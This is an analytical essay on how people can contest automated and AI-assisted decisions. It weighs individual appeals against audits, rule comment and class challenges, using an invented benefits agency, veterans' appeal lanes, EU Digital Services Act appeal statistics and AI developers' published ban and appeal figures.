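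In August 2025, OpenAI compared how more than 1,000 people ranked alternative answers to contentious prompts with how a model ranked them by applying OpenAI's Model Spec. The rankings mostly agreed. Where they didn't, OpenAI drafted changes to the Spec, then adopted some and postponed or rejected others.

Anthropic, another AI developer, ran an experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. About 1,000 Americans proposed 1,127 principles for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on them. The voting software favours statements that different groups of voters all support, much as RadicalxChange recommends. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other in tests covering nine social categories and did about as well in language and mathematics.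 It was a research model, so the experiment did not change the rules of the product that people were using.

These exercises resist flooding because the company recruits the participants, so an adversary can't submit 40,000 rankings uninvited. But they count preferences, which public comment under administrative law is meant to avoid. If a participant notices a factual mistake in the Spec, their ranking gets no extra weight. The company also chooses the questions and can ignore the answers without having to justify that to a court.

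The Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its decisions about posts, comes closer to notice and comment. It usually takes up a disputed case, invites anyone to write in, and publishes a reasoned decision. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on the post, but it only has to respond publicly to recommendations on the underlying policy.

The Oversight Board received 9,666 comments on Facebook's January 2021 suspension of Donald Trump. It upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions. Facebook filled this gap by publishing a scale of penalties for public figures during unrest, and set Trump's suspension at two years.

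A smaller consultation probably affected more people. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals. The word accounted for more removals than any other. After receiving about 100 comments and doing its own research, the Board concluded in March 2024 that the blanket ban was wrong because the word has several meanings. Meta agreed that July to remove such posts only if they also showed signs of violence or broke another rule.

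But Meta decides when to seek public comment. In January 2025 it loosened its rules on hateful conduct and announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States without a public consultation. Three months later, when the changes were already in force, the Oversight Board criticised Meta for acting hastily.

### Errors that come after the comment period

Commenters can only object to problems they can foresee. When the invented agency publishes its draft, nobody knows that the system will be wrong about a fifth of the people with the rare illness, because the system hasn't decided their cases yet. A test on old files might reveal the problem, if the agency thinks to break down the results by illness. The July software update that raises the error rate from 5% to 8% also comes too late for comment, and the agency may not regard an update as a change to the rule.

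Public comment also can't prevent the system from misapplying a sound rule. The draft might say that the system considers the claimant's most recent medical report, and nobody would object. But the software could then misread one type of form and wrongly deny 6,000 people. None of the three cut-offs in the table would help them, because the error is in how the software reads the report.

An agency can solve part of the timing problem by inviting comment more than once. American law lets anyone petition an agency to change a rule, and a petition with audit figures would be much stronger than one with anecdotes. The agency could also reopen comment on a fixed schedule and publish its audit results, alarms and reasons for reversals alongside the rule. Commenters could then ask why the rare illness has an error rate of 20%. However, each round gives an adversary another chance to flood the agency,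 and wrongful denials can build up during a long gap between rounds. If the July update went live just after one round closed and the next was two years away, the system would wrongly deny about 12,000 more people than at the old rate before anyone could comment on the update.

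## What people lose without an individual appeal

A better rule doesn't help a claimant whose hospital sent her latest medical report to the wrong office. An auditor would read the same incomplete file as the AI system and agree with the denial. The mistake stands unless she can tell someone about the missing report.

In the invented benefit system, 4,000 of the year's 10,000 wrongful denials are scattered mistakes like this one. If the agency abolished individual appeals and relied on the systemic channels, an audit or a class challenge could lead it to repair the software and rerun the year's denials. That would help nearly all of the 6,000 people affected by the misread form, whereas appeals corrected only 1,620 of those cases before AI tools. But appeals also corrected 1,080 of the 4,000 scattered mistakes, and the audit would find about 40.

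In the first year, the agency makes about 6,000 corrections instead of 2,700. After engineers have fixed the software, though, the next year's 4,000 wrongful denials are all one-off mistakes, and the agency has given up the individual appeals that would have corrected about 1,080 of them. New shared faults will appear from time to time, but the better the systemic channels work, the larger the share of remaining errors that only an appeal can correct.

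Because AI drafting helps more people appeal, abolishing appeals would also do more harm. If 60% of wrongly denied people now appeal, as in the earlier example, reviewers with enough time could correct 2,160 of the one-off mistakes each year.

| | Shared faults | One-off mistakes | Wrongful grants | Speed | New facts | Hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual appeal | Corrects them for people who appeal | Corrects them for people who appeal | Misses them and creates some | Weeks with a short queue, years with a long one | Yes | Yes |
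| Aggregate audit | Finds the larger ones | Counts them but corrects few | Finds them | Up to a year | Only if auditors look outside the file | No |
| Error monitoring | Shows when one began | Misses them | Detects a rise if it samples grants | About five weeks in the example | Through reports, which may be false | No |
| Class challenge | Can force repair and payment for everyone | Misses them | Misses them | Years | Mostly when people claim payment | For the few who lead the case |
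| Rule comment | Can prevent foreseeable ones | Misses them | Can reduce them through the cut-off | Before the rule applies | Only about the rule | In writing, on the rule |

In their recommendations on how the US government should use automated decisions, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) point out that letting people challenge decisions is a valuable way to discover systemic errors. An agency that abolished appeals would lose this source of clues about its errors, as would lawyers looking for class challenges.

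### The case for reviewing the system instead

The law professor Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came out only because one person took the trouble to investigate. The story seems to show that everyone should be entitled to have a person look into their case.

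Huq disagrees, because people whose claims the system correctly refused, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors, would have the same right. He expects that whether people appeal will depend more on their wealth, social class and knowledge than on the merits of their claims. Reviewers would then hear both true and false stories, with no easy way to tell them apart. In a welfare programme, each false story that succeeds takes money that could have gone to someone in need.

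*When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, a shorter version of his argument published in Psyche, applies it to exams. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate cancelled its exams because of the pandemic and gave 175,000 students grades based on coursework and on data about past results and individual schools. If wealthy parents complained most, and reviewers sometimes raised grades that had been right, appeals could increase the number of wrong grades.

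Whether that happens depends on how much likelier wrongly denied people are to appeal. The invented system has 19 rightly denied people for every wrongly denied one. If reviewers reverse 90% of wrongful denials and 10% of rightful ones, appeals reduce the total number of errors only if wrongly denied people are at least

19 × 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 2.1

times as likely to appeal. Before AI tools they were 30 times as likely, and appeals cut the year's errors from 26,000 to 23,490. If better letters raise the rate of mistaken reversals to 20%, the break-even ratio rises to 4.2. In the AI example with one appeal each, the actual ratio is only 3, which is why appeals did net harm there if the two kinds of error are equally bad.

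Wealth can have the same effect without AI. Suppose a quarter of the denied people are well off, and 10% of that group appeal whether or not the system was right, compared with 1% of everyone else. Reviewers would correct about 290 wrongful denials and create about 620 wrongful grants. They would correct 9% of the wrongful denials of well-off people and less than 1% of everyone else's.

AI tools strengthen the point about numbers, because they let many more rightly denied people appeal. But they probably weaken the point about wealth. Shin and colleagues estimated that the people who used AI to complain about American banks would otherwise have done worse than other customers.

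Huq also argues that human review makes algorithmic decisions less accurate. In several studies, probation officers who overrode a statistical prediction of reoffending did worse than the prediction alone. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) reports a similar problem in an online experiment. When people chose between equally accurate recommendations from an algorithm and a person, 66% preferred the algorithm. That share rose by 7 percentage points if they could adjust the recommendation, but their adjustments made the final decisions worse.

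These studies mostly concern people second-guessing a prediction, whereas an appellant can supply a fact that the system never had. Michigan's fraud system, MiDAS, is harder to reconcile with his view. Psyche reports that about 85% of the system's 40,195 automated fraud findings were false, compared with about 44% when people worked with the software. It fairly describes the second figure as not much better than flipping a coin, but that is still about half the automated error rate. The people may, however, have handled easier cases.

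If appellants keep raising facts that turn out to matter, Huq would add those facts to the system so that it decides everyone's case correctly. He also notes that the law often fixes in advance which facts count, so a reviewer can't consider any others. Neither point helps the claimant whose medical report is missing, because the law already counts medical reports and a better model still wouldn't have hers.

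He argues that a wrong result doesn't by itself prove that the state wronged Catherine Taylor. Criminal courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt and accept that some convictions will be mistaken, so he thinks the proper question is whether a flawed system classified her. But a criminal defendant gets an individual trial before being convicted and can usually appeal afterwards.

He suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision rather than a human one. The system making it must not rely on flawed data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. Psyche would enforce this through mandatory audits or an ombudsman. His *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State* favors advance regulation combined with aggregate litigation. He allows that individual review might still help diagnose systemic problems.

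Capable adversaries make the case against individual appeals stronger than it was in 2020, because AI can now write a letter for an Elizabeth Taylor as well as for a Catherine Taylor. But the proposed replacement also has weaknesses, since forged evidence can fool an audit and a decision-maker can define "error" to exclude its own mistakes. Researchers showed that quality reviewers at the Board of Veterans' Appeals were missing errors, and they could do so largely because veterans could still take their own cases to a court, whose rulings could be compared with the reviews. Without appeals, an agency could report the same reassuring accuracy rate, and outsiders would find it much harder to dispute.

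### The case for an individual right

American proposals for regulating AI focus on system-wide measures such as audits and impact assessments. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), law professors Kaminski and Urban argue for adding an individual right to contest decisions, modeled on due process and applied to companies as well as government.

Kaminski's earlier *Binary Governance* explains why she thinks systemic measures are not enough. People want to regulate algorithms because they worry about consequences such as error and bias, about human dignity, and about whether the algorithm's reasoning is a legitimate basis for a decision. An audit deals mainly with the consequences. She argues that no single approach can handle all three concerns, and proposes combining individual rights with systemic regulation.

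American administrative law has long relied on a similar combination of individual hearings and public rulemaking. Citron writes in *Technological Due Process* that hearings allow focused advocacy and rulemaking allows broad participation, so each compensates for the limits of the other. If an agency with an automated system offers only rule comment, a claimant can argue about how the system should treat medical reports in general but has nowhere to say that hers is missing.

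Good results for a group also don't guarantee fair treatment for each member. Suárez Ferreira, Slavkovik and Casillas (2025) note in *Am I Being Treated Fairly?* that a system can pass a statistical test of fairness between groups, such as men and women, and still treat an individual unfairly, and that efforts to equalise the groups can even cause the unfairness. They think people should be able to find out whether a decision about them was fair, and use what they learn to contest it.

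They concede that people don't always need to check for themselves. Patients take prescribed drugs without testing them because the drugs meet set standards and the prescriber is qualified and accountable. They think AI decisions still lack that kind of oversight. If it improved, the case for individual checking would weaken but not disappear, because even with a good drug regulator, a patient still has to be able to tell the doctor about an allergy.

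An individual right is vulnerable because adversaries have it too. Kaminski and Urban study four existing procedures, including Article 22(3) of the GDPR, which lets people contest a decision but doesn't specify how much review they are owed, so someone trying to exhaust the reviewers could demand a great deal. Another, the American law on disputed credit card charges, has fixed steps and deadlines, which are easier for a company to plan for, but fixed steps are also easy to automate. A third, the American procedure for removing copyrighted material from websites, already handles large numbers of software-generated notices.

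A right to appeal also doesn't add reviewers. In the AI example with one appeal each, 44,000 people have the right but only 10,000 get a hearing. Kaminski and Urban make a good case that everyone should have some way to contest a decision, but an agency would still have to decide whose appeal to hear first.

### Being heard when the outcome stands

Appeals can matter even when they don't correct errors, because people who lose may still value being heard and given reasons. Mashaw, who also wrote the early report on auditing welfare decisions, argued that people need to explain and justify their actions, and that losing the chance to do so "denies our self-worth". Others hold that the law can claim a citizen's allegiance only if it treats her as a responsible participant in decisions about her.

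*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) objects to the kind of calculation that favors 6,000 corrections over 2,700. It argues that vulnerable people should not be induced to give up basic rights, even if they are projected to be better off under some abstract form of utilitarianism.

Huq doubts that dignity requires a human decision-maker. A few minutes with a hostile official can be humiliating, and some welfare claimants might rather deal with a machine that doesn't judge them. He suspects the wish for a human reviewer may be a habit that later generations won't share. He also notes that governments often act without giving reasons, and that the designers of an algorithm build their reasons into it. He admits he may not have a complete reply to people who think a state is legitimate only if it involves citizens personally in its decisions.

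Some of this is persuasive, but reasons built into a model are not much use to someone who has been refused. The woman in the disability case wants to know which report counted against her, and she can't learn that from choices a designer made two years earlier.

A more practical objection is that a hearing is worth little if reviewers have no time to conduct it. Suppose the invented agency's reviewers can spend an average of one hour on each of 10,000 appeals. If they had to hear all 44,000, each would get less than 14 minutes, or about six if each person could appeal up to three times. A reviewer with six minutes can't read a long letter and check it against the record, so he will probably skim it and uphold the denial. That doesn't meet the standard in *Goldberg v. Kelly* for any appellant. According to the lecture slides *Contestability and Law*, the Supreme Court said in that case that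 the opportunity to be heard must fit the capacities and circumstances of the people concerned.

The time objection applies much less to giving reasons. An agency can send every claimant a specific written explanation without adding hearings, provided the system records what it relied on. The explanations would also help adversaries rewrite their letters, but without an appeal they could only submit those letters with a new claim.

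### How fair people find a decision with an appeal

Whether people think a decision is fair depends heavily on whether they win. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) randomly assigned online survey participants to different descriptions of an algorithm and different results. Getting a good result affected their fairness ratings more than learning that the algorithm was strongly biased against certain groups. A survey of appellants would therefore reflect the overturn rate more than the quality of the hearings.

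Experiments on appeals have had conflicting results. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested several forms of appeal against automated content moderation. None of them made people feel more in control, or rate the decision as fairer or the system as more accountable or trustworthy, than having no appeal. Many participants used their written appeals to contest the purpose of moderation or the use of automation as well as the decision.

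In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people about high-stakes and low-stakes automated loan decisions. They varied whether the applicant got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the process and whether the applicant could contest the result. Being able to contest the result made the procedure seem fairer. Explanations improved ratings of the information people received, and the researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference.

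Differences in setting may explain the disagreement. A loan applicant can point to a wrong income figure, and an appeal is a sensible way to correct it. People whose social media posts are removed often object to the rule itself, which the reviewer can't change. If that is right, appeals are most satisfying to people who have facts to offer.

People also have preferences about how their appeals are heard. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), by Lyons, Wijenayake, Miller and Velloso, participants chose between review processes and preferred those with a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a short wait. Their reasons for finding a process fair included dignity and being properly understood, but also a better chance of winning.

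In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) proposed that people prefer human reviewers because humans seem easier to influence. They found that this preference was stronger among people with a greater desire for control over their lives. A capable adversary would also want a human reviewer because humans seem easier to influence.

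More recent work suggests that adding a human is not enough. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a study of how a city might enforce its rules, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that who made a decision affected how fair people thought it was, because it changed how competent and honest they judged the decision-maker to be. A poorly trained contractor who approves whatever the software suggests might not reassure anyone.

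The participants in these experiments were mostly reacting to invented cases and had not lost a real income, so the results are weak evidence about people like the disability claimant. A decision-maker could also inflate its ratings by offering an appeal that almost never changes a decision.

### Who bears the loss

Losing individual appeals hurts small groups disproportionately, because an appeal may be the only remedy that works for them. If a fault wrongs only 100 people, the audit may miss it, and their claims total $200,000, too little to pay for a lawsuit. Rule comment helps only if someone foresaw the problem.

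People with unusual cases don't belong to any group. Someone may have two mild conditions that together make work impossible, or a job history that no form has a box for. Courts can be unsympathetic to isolated mistakes. Police once arrested a man named Herring on a warrant that had been recalled months earlier, because nobody had updated the database. In 2009 the Supreme Court let his conviction stand, partly because it did not regard the mistake as systematic. The Volokh Conspiracy's *System Errors and Due Process* questions how the justices could have been sure of that. Herring was wrongly arrested whether or not the mistake was systematic, though the distinction matters to an agency deciding how to improve its records.

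The delay harms people with urgent cases. A woman whose benefit stops in March may lose her home before an annual audit finds the fault, and even a monitoring alarm only starts the work of reopening old files. Class members can wait years for payment, as Robodebt's victims did. Delay is worse in medical care because money paid years later can't replace treatment, and the patients in the UnitedHealth case had died before the suit began.

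An individual appeal is faster only if reviewers reach it in time. An adversary who fills the queue could cause delays like those in Medicare's appeals backlog for everyone behind them.

Abolishing formal appeals might not put people on an equal footing either. Levesque (2024) uses "analog privilege" to describe how elites keep human attention while AI systems handle everyone else, with legal services and content moderation as examples. A wealthy claimant without a right of appeal can still hire a lawyer or find an official who will look at the file. Huq is probably right that formal appeals favour the well off, but informal appeals, which nobody counts, may favour them more.

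### Who gains

A systemic repair mostly helps people who never appeal. It reaches nearly all of the 4,380 people whose misread forms the appeals process left uncorrected, and 4,200 of them had not filed an appeal.

Some people gain from group challenges because they could never have won alone. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) notes that certain AI injuries can be shown statistically only at the group level. Hiring software that rejects older applicants slightly too often could cause such an injury.

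Avoiding wrongful grants also saves money. In the AI example, hearing one appeal from each person would create 7,600 wrongful grants, costing $15.2 million at $2,000 each. An agency with a fixed budget could spend that money on people who are entitled to it, though it isn't obliged to.

The best arrangement for a wrongly denied person depends on whether she would appeal and how long the queue is. Systemic channels alone give her about a 60% chance of correction, if the agency repairs the shared fault and reopens the old files. Someone who would never appeal is better off with that arrangement. Someone who always appeals is better off with individual appeals when the queue is short, because she wins 90% of the time. When 44,000 people appeal and reviewers choose 10,000 at random, her chance falls to about 20%, so she too does better under the systemic channels. But someone who already knows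 that her denial is a one-off mistake is still better off in the crowded queue, because the systemic channels give her only about a 1% chance.

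## Systems that keep a limited individual appeal

An agency can let people contest decisions about them without promising everyone a full hearing. In the invented system, 44,000 people appeal once AI tools make appealing easy, and reviewers can hear 10,000. If nobody writes a rule for choosing among them, the queue will favour people who are able to wait. mySociety argues that public bodies facing a real limit should state their rationing criteria and make them fit the purpose of the service.

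### Limits on who appeals and what they raise

The simplest limit is one appeal per person for each decision. It stops people from appealing again until they win. In the example with three appeals each, repeat attempts took up more than half of the hearings. But the limit does nothing about 44,000 different people who each appeal once, or about the length of their letters.

The agency also has to know who is appealing. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity checks for the most exposed services, because software can then limit the number of appeals per person. More than 100 jurisdictions have some kind of digital identity system, but their quality varies widely, and people without accepted documents would be unable to appeal. A benefits agency already knows whom it refused, so a code on each decision letter would be enough to identify appellants, as it would for error reports.

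A one-appeal limit is also harsh on people who file too early. A claimant who appeals in April and receives a decisive medical report in June has already used her only appeal, so the rule needs an exception for new evidence.

An agency could go further and limit appeals to new, checkable facts. An appellant would have to name something missing from the file or recorded wrongly by the system, and staff would have to be able to confirm it. The refusal letter would therefore have to list the facts the system relied on. An appellant could write "My doctor examined me in May and her report isn't in the file", but four pages on the purpose of the regulations would not qualify, even if a chatbot had written them well. This would remove most of the advantage of persuasive writing, but it would also shut out people who dispute a judgment rather than a fact. A claimant who can't work because of two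 mild conditions may have no new fact to offer, because the file already mentions both.

### Choosing which appeals get a full hearing

An agency can reserve full hearings for severe or irreversible harm, such as losing a home, a main income or medical treatment, and give everyone else a short check of the file. This protects people whom a late correction would help little. Appellants would soon learn to exaggerate their losses, so the agency should judge severity from its own records where it can, for example by checking whether the benefit was the claimant's only income. People whose loss looks small in the records would not get a full hearing. Severity also doesn't indicate whether a decision was wrong, so reviewers would still spend most of their hearings on correct denials.

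Random selection would give each of the 44,000 appellants a 23% chance of a full hearing, however well their letter was written. An adversary could still improve their odds by filing more appeals, so a lottery needs the limit of one per person. A lottery excludes no particular group, but it turns away about three-quarters of appellants, including people with urgent and obvious cases. mySociety describes a compromise at the British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences. The Academy scores applications and chooses at random among those above a cut-off, which saves work for both sides because near-equal applications don't have to be ranked. If too many appeals contain a checkable fact, an appeals body could choose among them in the same way.

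### Making one appeal count for many

When thousands of appeals raise the same question, a reviewer can decide a few test cases in full and apply the answer to the rest. In the invented system, 20,000 denied people used the form that the software misreads, and 6,000 of them were wrongly denied. If 3,600 of those 6,000 appeal, along with a fifth of the other 14,000, then 6,400 appeals depend on whether the software reads that form correctly. A handful of hearings is enough to settle that question.

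AI tools can word all 6,400 letters differently, so the agency should group appeals by details in its records, such as the form and the software version, instead of by their text. People whose cases only look alike lose their individual hearing unless they can ask to leave the group. The decision-maker can also avoid the shared question by conceding a test case, as the Australian government did in Deanna Amato's Robodebt case. To prevent that, reviewers could pick several test cases at random and keep the power to decide the question after a settlement.

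A stronger rule would require a review of all similar decisions whenever a reversal reveals a shared fault. Of the designs described here, this one does the most for people who never file anything. An adversary could try to trigger expensive reviews by alleging invented faults, so a reviewer should first confirm the fault in a small random sample. The rule must also define which decisions count as similar.

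OpenAI ran into that problem on 5 June 2026, when it suspended many ChatGPT accounts by mistake. A copy of the company's status notice in Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) shows that OpenAI restored the wrongly suspended accounts in bulk in under three hours. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026), a user on the company's forum, complained that people who had appealed at once and lost were left out because OpenAI treats appeal decisions as final. A staff member replied that his ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialist team had reviewed it by hand. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it. Support staff confirmed, however, that they could not reopen a final decision. An agency that combined such a rule with bulk corrections would risk denying them to the people who appealed first.

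### A combination in numbers

Suppose the invented agency combines several of these rules. Each person gets one appeal, reviewers hear only appeals with a checkable fact, and any shared fault triggers a rerun of similar decisions. The agency uses 6,000 of its 10,000 reviews for these appeals and the other 4,000 for an audit, split equally between denials and grants.

As before, 6,000 wrongly denied and 38,000 rightly denied people want to appeal. Assume that 3,600 of the wrongly denied (60%) can name a checkable fact, and so can 2,400 of the rightly denied, who have either a real document that changes nothing or a forged one. For convenience, these numbers exactly fill the 6,000 places. Reviewers still reverse 90% of wrongful denials. Because they now check a fact instead of weighing a letter, assume that they mistakenly reverse 10% of rightful denials, as they did before AI tools, rather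 than 20%.

The hearings then correct 3,240 wrongful denials and create 240 wrongful grants. About 1,940 of the corrections, or 37 a week, involve the misread form, so staff who record the reason for each correction will find the fault long before the audit is finished. Rerunning the repaired software on the 20,000 files that contain the form corrects nearly all 6,000 errors caused by misreading it and, as in the class challenge example, wrongly approves 280 people.

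| | Shared-fault errors corrected | One-off errors corrected | Wrongful grants created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open appeals, 10,000 heard at random | 740 | 490 | 1,730 |
| Open appeals, plus the rerun | Nearly 6,000 | 490 | 2,010 |
| Fact-based hearings and audit, plus the rerun | Nearly 6,000 | 1,300 | 520 |

Most of the gain comes from the rerun, which an agency with open appeals could also do if it sorted its reversals by cause. The fact rule adds about 800 corrections of one-off mistakes and avoids about 1,500 wrongful grants. The audit adds only a few dozen corrections, which the table leaves out, but the agency still needs the audit to measure wrongful grants.

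With enough reviewers to hear all 44,000 appeals, the agency could correct 2,160 one-off mistakes instead of 1,300, but the hearings would produce 7,600 wrongful grants instead of 240. That is between eight and nine extra wrongful grants for each extra correction. Someone who thinks a wrongful denial is ten times as bad as a wrongful grant should want the extra reviewers.

The result depends on sorting appeals quickly and receiving few forgeries. Sorting the 44,000 appeals at five minutes each would take about 3,700 hours, more than a third of the reviewers' year if a hearing takes an hour. The form therefore has to do most of the sorting, by asking for the fact, the document and a person who can confirm it. If another 10,000 people who were rightly denied attach an invented fact, there will be 16,000 appeals for 6,000 hearings. Reviewers would then correct only about 490 one-off mistakes,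 the same as with the open queue, even if they caught forgeries as reliably as other bad appeals.

### Whom stricter entry rules shut out

The main objection to these limits, which Schmitz and colleagues raise against fees, is that they fall hardest on people who already struggle. Requiring documents has the same drawback, since getting a doctor's letter takes time and sometimes money.

Suppose a quarter of the wrongly denied appellants find paperwork very hard, and only 30% of that group can name a checkable fact, compared with 70% of the others. The overall share is still 60%. If the denials are one-off mistakes, the struggling group has a 27% chance of correction and the others have a 63% chance. In the open queue with 10,000 hearings, everyone has about a 20% chance.

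The fact rule therefore creates a large gap but still leaves the struggling group slightly better off than a lottery among 44,000 people would. The group loses that advantage if fewer than 23% of its members can meet the rule, because the chance of a hearing in the open queue is 23%. The rule also hurts the group when the queue is short. Before AI tools, everyone who appealed got a hearing, and the same rule would have cut this group's chance from 90% to 27%. An agency should be able to show that it has too many appeals before it introduces such a rule, and should drop the rule when the queue clears.

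Staff can also request the report themselves, so that a claimant only has to name the doctor and the month. The struggling group might then meet the rule as often as the average appellant. That would add about 180 hearings for one-off mistakes and correct about 160 of them, though more people who were rightly denied would also get through.

The FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) draws on a survey, conducted from January to March 2026, of 193 current and recent officials who process American freedom-of-information requests. Many said they sort simple requests from complex ones and call requesters to narrow down what they need. A few wanted to ban or charge people who abuse the system. The report's one formal recommendation was that agencies regularly check whether they have enough staff and technology. Backlogs had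 risen 27% across agencies in a year when many lost staff, so AI-written requests were not the only cause of the strain.

A small lottery could also show what the fact rule misses. If reviewers used 500 of the 4,000 audit reviews for randomly chosen appeals that failed the rule, they would find about 32 wrongly denied people. This would correct few errors per review, but the agency would learn who those people were and why they had no fact to offer.

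### Separate lanes for American veterans

Since 2019, the VA has used a version of the split between facts and argument. Under a 2017 law, a veteran who disagrees with a decision chooses one of three lanes, described in *Now More Than Ever* (Hennings, 2026). In a Higher-Level Review, a more senior official reviews the same evidence. A Supplemental Claim lets the veteran submit new evidence. The third lane is an appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose earlier quality checks proved unreliable. The Board has separate dockets for direct review, evidence submission and hearings.

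Appeals over simple errors no longer have to wait behind cases that need a hearing, and every veteran can still argue their case. A veteran who loses can file a Supplemental Claim and keep the original date for back pay, as long as they pursue the case without a break. This helps veterans whose evidence arrives late, but it sets no firm limit on repeat attempts.

The results so far are mixed. VA processed more than three million claims in the 2025 fiscal year, its fastest pace ever, and the backlog of first claims fell below 100,000. Hennings points out that faster decisions are not necessarily accurate, and that wrongly denied claims come back later through the lanes. Just under 36,000 cases from the old system were still unresolved in July 2025, six years after the change, so VA and the courts have had to apply two sets of rules at once. A veteran who chooses the wrong lane can lose the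 chance to submit evidence or have a hearing. This hidden entry barrier probably does the most harm to people without a representative.

AI-written evidence is also a problem in the evidence lane. Some companies sell letters that link a disability to military service for as little as $25 a month. Software writes the letters in minutes, with no medical examination. Hennings, who describes this risk, is a lawyer at a firm that represents veterans, and such companies compete with firms like his, but the same risk weakens the fact rule in the example. VA now has a programme that flags suspicious medical forms.

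### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, combines individual appeals with audits and public reporting. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give reasons, and the user can complain to the platform free of charge under Article 20. The platform may use software to handle the complaint but can't leave the decision to software alone. A user who disagrees with the outcome can go to a certified outside dispute body under Article 21, but its decisions do not bind the platform. Article 23 requires platforms to stop processing complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones, after a warning and for a reasonable time. The largest services must also pay for a yearly audit, and platforms must send their reasons for each restriction to a public database.

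According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms heard 165 million internal appeals in two years and reversed 30% of the contested decisions. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest services' reports for the latest half-year, July to December 2025. Services that disclosed results decided 45.3 million complaints and wholly or partly reversed 17.7 million decisions, or 39.1%. Reversal rates ranged from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online shop SHEIN. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose the results.

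Individual appeals can remain workable at very high volume if each one is brief. At one minute each, 45.3 million complaints would take about 755,000 hours, or the work of roughly 800 people for half a year. At ten minutes each, they would take about 8,000 people. A platform can afford that more easily than a benefits agency can, and a removed post usually needs less investigation than a medical history.

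The platforms reported 1.65 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in the half-year. YouTube imposed 1.52 million of them, more than one for every five complaints it decided. YouTube may receive more unfounded complaints than other platforms, or it may be quicker to call a complaint unfounded, and its low reversal rate fits either explanation. The company that a complaint is about also judges whether the complaint is unfounded, so an honest user who is often wrong, or often wrongly refused, could lose access to the process.

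Few people take their disputes to an outside body. Maynard counted 14,989 disputes sent to such bodies, and 85.5% of those decided went against the platform. Many of these were probably default decisions, so the figure doesn't necessarily show that the platforms' own reviews were poor. Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72% of them, the user won by default because the platform never sent the disputed content. When reviewers saw the content, they overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions.

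A user who wins by default may not benefit, since the platform can ignore the decision. The problem is worst for suspended accounts. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but saw the relevant content in fewer than 150, and it overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those. It took 65 days on average to decide a dispute. Its caseload grew ninefold over the year, partly because it began to accept new kinds of dispute, so outside review may become harder to sustain.

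Systemic channels also have weaknesses. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that auditors gave 19 of 23 services a negative overall opinion. That opinion is a coarse measure, because auditors judged only 6% of individual obligations negatively. Complaint handling and measures against misuse were among the weakest areas. These audits test whether a service meets its legal duties but, unlike an aggregate audit, don't estimate how many posts it wrongly removed.

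The public database can't fill that gap. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*) collected 630 million statements of reasons that eight social networks submitted for the second half of 2025. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. X sent almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and its median delay was about 31 days. More fundamentally, the entries contain only metadata and can't be traced to a particular post, so outsiders can use them to count decisions but not to check whether a given decision was right.

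Regulators are another systemic channel. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025 about possible DSA breaches, mostly concerning inadequate reasons and awkward reporting systems. A regulator that enforced the duty to give reasons would improve millions of individual complaints.

### Appeals against bans at AI developers

AI developers face a harder version of the platforms' problem, because some banned users are criminals who use AI every day. In February 2026, OpenAI reported banning accounts behind a romance scam, fake law firms and a covert influence operation (The News International, *From dating scams to fake lawyers*). Anthropic (2026) described further cases of misuse in a September report. Giving such users specific reasons for a ban would help them avoid the next one.

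Anthropic publishes counts of its bans and appeals. The last row of the table uses figures it released in July (Anthropic, 2026), and the earlier rows use its updates from February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026.

| | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
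| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two half-years, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. The counts can't show whether the bans became less accurate, the reviewers more careful or the appellants more often innocent, or how many bans were wrong. If every reversal was right, at least 42,000 people were wrongly banned in the first half of 2026. If the 96.5% who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as appellants, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is surely too high, since operators of throwaway accounts have little reason to appeal, but only reviewing a random sample of bans could narrow the range.

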